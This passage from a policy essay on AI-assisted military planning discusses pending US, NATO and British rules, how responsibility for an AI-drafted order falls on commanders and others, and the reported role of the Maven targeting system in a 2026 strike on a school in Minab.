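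The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to be public. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the most recent, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

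People disagree about what the update should do. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment, and he asked the Pentagon how it would prevent this (Gallego, 2026). Just Security calls for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. Its proposed definition applies only to agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude most planning tools. But the paper also suggests covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, that wording would include planning tools and perhaps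 software that schedules fuel trucks.

Other American rules are broader but vaguer. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June memorandum requires AI systems across the national security agencies to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. This presumably covers planning tools. The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, are worded for the department's AI in general. Two of them call for relevant personnel to understand the technology and be able to audit it, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but neither specifies how a staff should check a plan.

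Congress may add its own rules, including a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate's draft as facing an uncertain path in Congress. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

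NATO's 2024 AI strategy sets six principles for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. They aren't limited to weapons, so they also apply to planning tools. Scherrenburg, who summarises them, thinks NATO still needs comprehensive guidelines for using AI. The principles in the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also reach beyond weapons. They cover human-centred AI, clear responsibility, understanding, reliability, and efforts to reduce bias and harm. A British staff officer reviewing an AI-written order at 03:00 would still have to work out what "understanding" requires.

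### Who answers for an AI-drafted order?

The commander who issues an order is accountable for it, even if software wrote every word. The June memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Blame should not fall on the software because, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues, a court can convict and punish a commander but not a machine.

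Other people can share the responsibility. Santoro would extend the distinction that armed forces already make between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI systems. He believes the legal framework exists, but armed forces still have to apply it to these new roles.

Suppose an AI-drafted order puts a missile team where it has to fire past the hospital, and a missile hits a ward. A commander who asked about the hospital and received a wrong map has probably made a mistake. A commander who signed the order without reading it looks negligent. A procurement officer who skipped the required evaluation might also look negligent, as might an engineer who knew the model dropped prohibitions in long conversations and told nobody. An officer responsible for checking the missile positions would answer for that check, but the commander would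 remain responsible for the order.

Making a commander accountable for an order doesn't give them the means to check it. A commander with ten minutes to read a 60-page order can't examine it properly, and punishing them afterwards won't make the next order safer. Investigators also can't tell from the signed order alone whether the tool left out the hospital, an officer deleted it, or the commander never mentioned it. They can find out if the staff keeps the prompts, the software version, the successive drafts and the names of the people who checked them.

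### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best-known recent case of AI-assisted targeting, but it offers only limited evidence about planning. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

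Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, *Outlook India* reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

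Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pace was high. Lacey reports over 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds.

These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people can work at once and staffs can prepare targets weeks ahead. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours of work, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The public figures don't show whether anyone carried out such a review.

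If the reports about Minab are right, they show how final approval can fail. A person who sees only an old record describing a building as a military site may approve a strike on it in good faith. More time with the record wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a recent photograph might. If somebody gave a warning and others ignored it, a human was involved but had too little influence. And if people relied too much on the software, Amodei's point that a human makes the final decision isn't very reassuring.

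A planning tool that relies on an old database could fail in a similar way. If the database lists the hospital by the bridge as an empty building, the tool could apply a ban on attacking hospitals and still plan an attack on that one. Better instructions about the commander's intent wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the facts the tool uses.

The Minab strike can't show whether planning software misreads a commander's intent, how often staffs catch the software's errors, or whether a staff without AI would have avoided the strike. Maven is mainly a targeting system, and the reported explanations for the strike concern what people knew about one building, not what a commander wanted the operation to achieve.
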